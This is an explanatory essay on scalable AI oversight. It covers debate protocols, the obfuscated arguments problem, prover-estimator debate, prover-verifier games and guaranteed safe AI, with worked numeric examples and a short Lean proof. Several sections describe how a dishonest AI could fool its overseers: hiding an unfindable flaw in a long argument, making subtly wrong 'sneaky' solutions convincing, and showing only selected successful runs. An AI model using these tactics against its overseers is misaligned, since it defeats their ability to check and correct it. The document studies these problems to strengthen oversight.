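| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add a few numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For primes up to one million, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

The same narrowing can work without numbers. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one system writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. A person can check which version the program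 uses without understanding the rest of the code.

Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes it contains. The 2018 analysis assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he can find out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed this assumption with protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

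### A flaw that neither side can find

If the debaters instead narrow the dispute step by step, a dishonest one can exploit Bob's limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error but no clue to where it was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is a quick test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. If *p* is a prime larger than 2, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation does not use its factors, 7 and 13.

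Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows from a quick primality test that one of these two claims is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out which for a number like this. If he guesses, he has an even chance of being right, and Alice then splits the half he chose in two. He would have to guess correctly about 1,024 times in a row to reach the factor. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

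Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, since Bob could explain to the judge that mistakes in an argument about factors are unusually hard to find. They worried more about their physics debates. A dishonest debater could choose a subclaim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. The debater could then argue that the subclaim supported the answer, and repeat the process. After ten such steps in defense of a wrong answer, about five subclaims would be false, and the debater would not know which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they had studied.

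Checking a few steps at random hardly helps. Suppose a safety argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten of them will miss the mistake 99 percent of the time. The judge would also find no mistake in a correct argument, so if the argument was equally likely to be correct or to have one wrong step, ten successful checks raise the probability that it is correct from 50 to 50.3 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

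Lean avoids the problem because its kernel can check every step, even in a proof as long as one of the Riemann hypothesis might be. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, without a formal language, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument.

### Betting on where the error is

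Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she got its direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

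Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. This rejects the argument without singling out any step. If a person then checks the subclaim Alice picks, her possible bets pay as follows:

| Alice's bet | If the subclaim is true (9 in 10) | If it is false (1 in 10) | Average |
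|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent is too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 90 percent is too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

So Alice gains nothing on average from hiding a flaw she can't find herself. If her argument is correct and Bob gives low probabilities anyway, she can bet that they are too low and win. The available rewards grow with each round, so catching Bob late makes up for anything she lost earlier.

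The guarantee for honest arguments requires stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve trials found that a drug works, but two of those eight, picked at random, should have found the opposite. The correct results are split six to six, so the conclusion that most trials favor the drug is wrong. Each of the eight had only a 25 percent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps fails if one step, picked at random, is wrong. Each step has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 10.

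The number of debates needed before the rewards are useful for training grows roughly like *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would take about 1,000 debates for the drug trials and 100,000 for the proof, so the method suits mathematical proofs poorly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. If Alice has a correct argument but no stable one, the protocol rejects it. This protects people from false claims but also means that some true ones are rejected.

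Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim in her honest argument. Bob may need more computing than Alice, and the general bound on how much more includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim in a round, which comes to 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, so real training would have to find the strategy some other way. The person at the end also has to judge correctly, and the paper leaves systematic human error as an open problem.

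According to the July 2026 version of this mathematical paper about oversight, an earlier version had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A judge in a debate has to follow an exchange between two systems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a single written solution easier to check. They trained a large language model, the prover, on school math problems with known answers. They rewarded it in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that did the same. At the start of each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds so that it learned to catch the tricks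 used in them.

The sneaky solutions became subtle. One late example calculates the paint needed for three rooms. It correctly adds up 1,150 square feet and divides by the 400 square feet a gallon covers, but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes the job takes four gallons when three would be enough. The rest of the calculation follows correctly from this number.

To find out whether people benefited, the team asked 75 of them to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each one, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Training a model only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to follow. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized solutions. With each round of the game, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as solutions the model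 had written before training, although the trained model was much better at math.

The gain came with a loss of accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The model reached about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for one trained only for correct answers. People also seemed to get worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on, though this result comes from a flawed pilot study with ten participants. If the result holds, this training makes a dishonest model harder to catch, even though it makes an honest one easier to check.

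Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but failed at a ten-thousandth and when the two were equal. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed these failures, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. That would be a serious problem if people were that far behind the systems they oversee.

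Later work reduced the loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used one model to solve a problem and another, a translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right on its own and 56.9 percent with the translator. A single model they trained with a method similar to the 2024 one got 22.3 percent.

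The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it also presented nearly all of the 43 percent of answers that were wrong. In training, Kim and Lee penalized it for making wrong answers look more convincing than average. They saw the solutions become shorter and better structured but did not test whether people could check them more reliably.

Both experiments needed known correct answers for training, and nobody has those for questions like whether a plan is safe. Kirchner and colleagues hope that if a model is trained on problems with known answers, its answers to other problems will also be easy to check, but they used only one set of school problems. The people in their test could probably have solved most of those problems themselves with more time.

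Even so, being able to check the final product may become more important, because reading a system's visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes stating mathematically the parts that debate leaves informal. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave. A safety specification describes what must not happen. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation.

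Suppose an AI system decides once a minute whether to let water into a tank that is 100 centimeters deep. A simple device stops it from doing so whenever the level is above 90. In Lean, the safety argument could look like this:

```
theorem tank_safe (level inflow : Nat)
    (rule : level ≤ 90)
    (model : inflow ≤ 5) :
    level + inflow ≤ 100 := by
  omega
```

The line labeled `rule` describes the device. The next line is the world model, in which at most 5 centimeters of water can flow in each minute. The inequality after it is the specification, and Lean is the verifier. The proof holds however the AI system makes its decisions, so nobody has to understand the system. This is a big advantage over proofs about the inside of a neural network, which have produced guarantees about a whole network only when it was very small.

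But even with the proof, the main risks remain in the world model and the specification. If a pressure surge lets in 15 centimeters, the tank overflows even though the theorem is still true. The specification also doesn't cover whether the water is clean. If a proof limits the risk of an accident to one in a million, but the world model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, people can only be sure that the total risk is at most about 1 percent.

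*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection. A world model only has to describe what is relevant to the specification, and it can make cautious assumptions. Engineers could assume an inflow of up to 10 centimeters, and the tank would still be safe. If they assumed 15, the device would have to stop the system at 85. They could also use several models and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. People can inspect these assumptions one by one, which they can't do with assumptions inside a neural network.

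The reply is convincing for a tank, where anyone can list the ways water gets in. It is much weaker for an AI system that advises a government or runs a company, because the model would have to cover every effect that matters for safety, including how people respond to the system. If engineers allowed for every response they couldn't rule out, the only provably safe system might be one that does nothing.

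Progress has been uneven. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still listed world models with formal guarantees and programs guaranteed to meet their specifications as areas that need research. In 2026, AI systems became able to write the long proofs that had made verified software expensive. One result is the verified kernel con-leche, a favorable case because a kernel's task has an exact mathematical definition. AI has made the verifier's work much easier, but people still have to decide whether the model and the specification are right.

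### Who writes the statement

These proposals all borrow from mathematics the idea that people can check what they could not have found. The Riemann hypothesis suited that idea especially well because experts had agreed on its formal statement before the proof arrived. The *Singapore Consensus* separates writing a specification from validating it, which means checking that people really want what it describes. Mathematicians had finished both tasks for the Riemann hypothesis, but the two tasks make up most of the work of checking a claim such as "this plan is safe".

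An AI system could draft the specification, but then it would be choosing the standard for judging its own work. The OpenAI release showed how easily a formal statement can differ from the claim people care about, even when no one intends to deceive. A vague safety specification leaves room for many more such differences than a theorem in number theory does.

Debaters don't state their claims formally, so they can change what a claim means partway through a debate. Barnes and Christiano saw dishonest debaters make an ambiguous claim and later pick whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of the AI debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. This fixes the meaning in advance, much as Mathlib's definition did for the hypothesis. But the debater still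 chose the words, and the judge may have understood them differently.

### Choosing which true things to show

A valid proof stays valid whatever other theorems people discover, but the case for a plan can fail when someone mentions one more fact. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. All of these statements can be true, but each new one may change the mind of the person judging the debate.

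A system that chooses the evidence can therefore mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it simulates a plan 20 times, the plan fails in five, and the system shows its overseers ten of the successes. They can check every run they see and find nothing wrong. If they picked ten of the 20 runs at random, they would see at least one failure 98 percent of the time.

Debate is meant to solve this by giving an opponent a reason to bring up whatever the first system left out. Irving and colleagues tried it with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, chosen by the debaters. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, but the judge was still wrong about one picture in nine, even though the debaters could not lie about a pixel.

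The opponent also has to know the missing fact. In the simulation example, Bob can't mention the five failures if only Alice has the records. Giving Bob the records would solve that, but a judge who has all the facts can still draw the wrong conclusion. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could combine correct claims into a misleading argument, so they let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines the effect of presentation by giving AI debaters one plan that fixes the facts and another that controls how they connect those facts to the conclusion.

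Prover-verifier games don't provide an opponent when a person reads the finished solution. This does little harm in school math, because a correct solution contains everything the reader needs to check it, but a recommendation about a plan never does.

### When a decision cannot wait

Mathematicians waited 16 years for a complete check of the Kepler proof, and the delay did little harm. But an overseer who has to approve an evacuation plan before a flood may have only two days. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90 percent confident in far more answers than they could justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Under a deadline, people may have to either trust an expert's judgment without a full argument or ignore it.

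Debate avoids some of the delay because it is mainly a way to train a system. Irving and colleagues note that the trained system can answer without a debate. But then nobody has checked that particular answer. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is likewise an average over many questions. It might be that the system answers at least 95 percent of them correctly, with no way to tell from the guarantee which answers are wrong, whereas a kernel checks each theorem individually.

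Another option is to treat every unfinished check as a refusal, as prover-estimator debate does with unstable arguments. This works when doing nothing is safe, as with a new product that can launch a month later, but it doesn't help with the flood, where refusing the plan is also dangerous.

Guaranteed safe AI handles deadlines best, because people do the slow work before the system starts running. The theorem about the tank covers every later minute, so people don't have to review each decision to let in water. They only have to check that the assumptions still hold. A flow meter can do that for the tank, and could shut the tap as soon as the inflow exceeded 5 centimeters a minute. An evacuation plan's assumptions include how thousands of frightened people will behave, which nobody can measure until the evacuation has begun.
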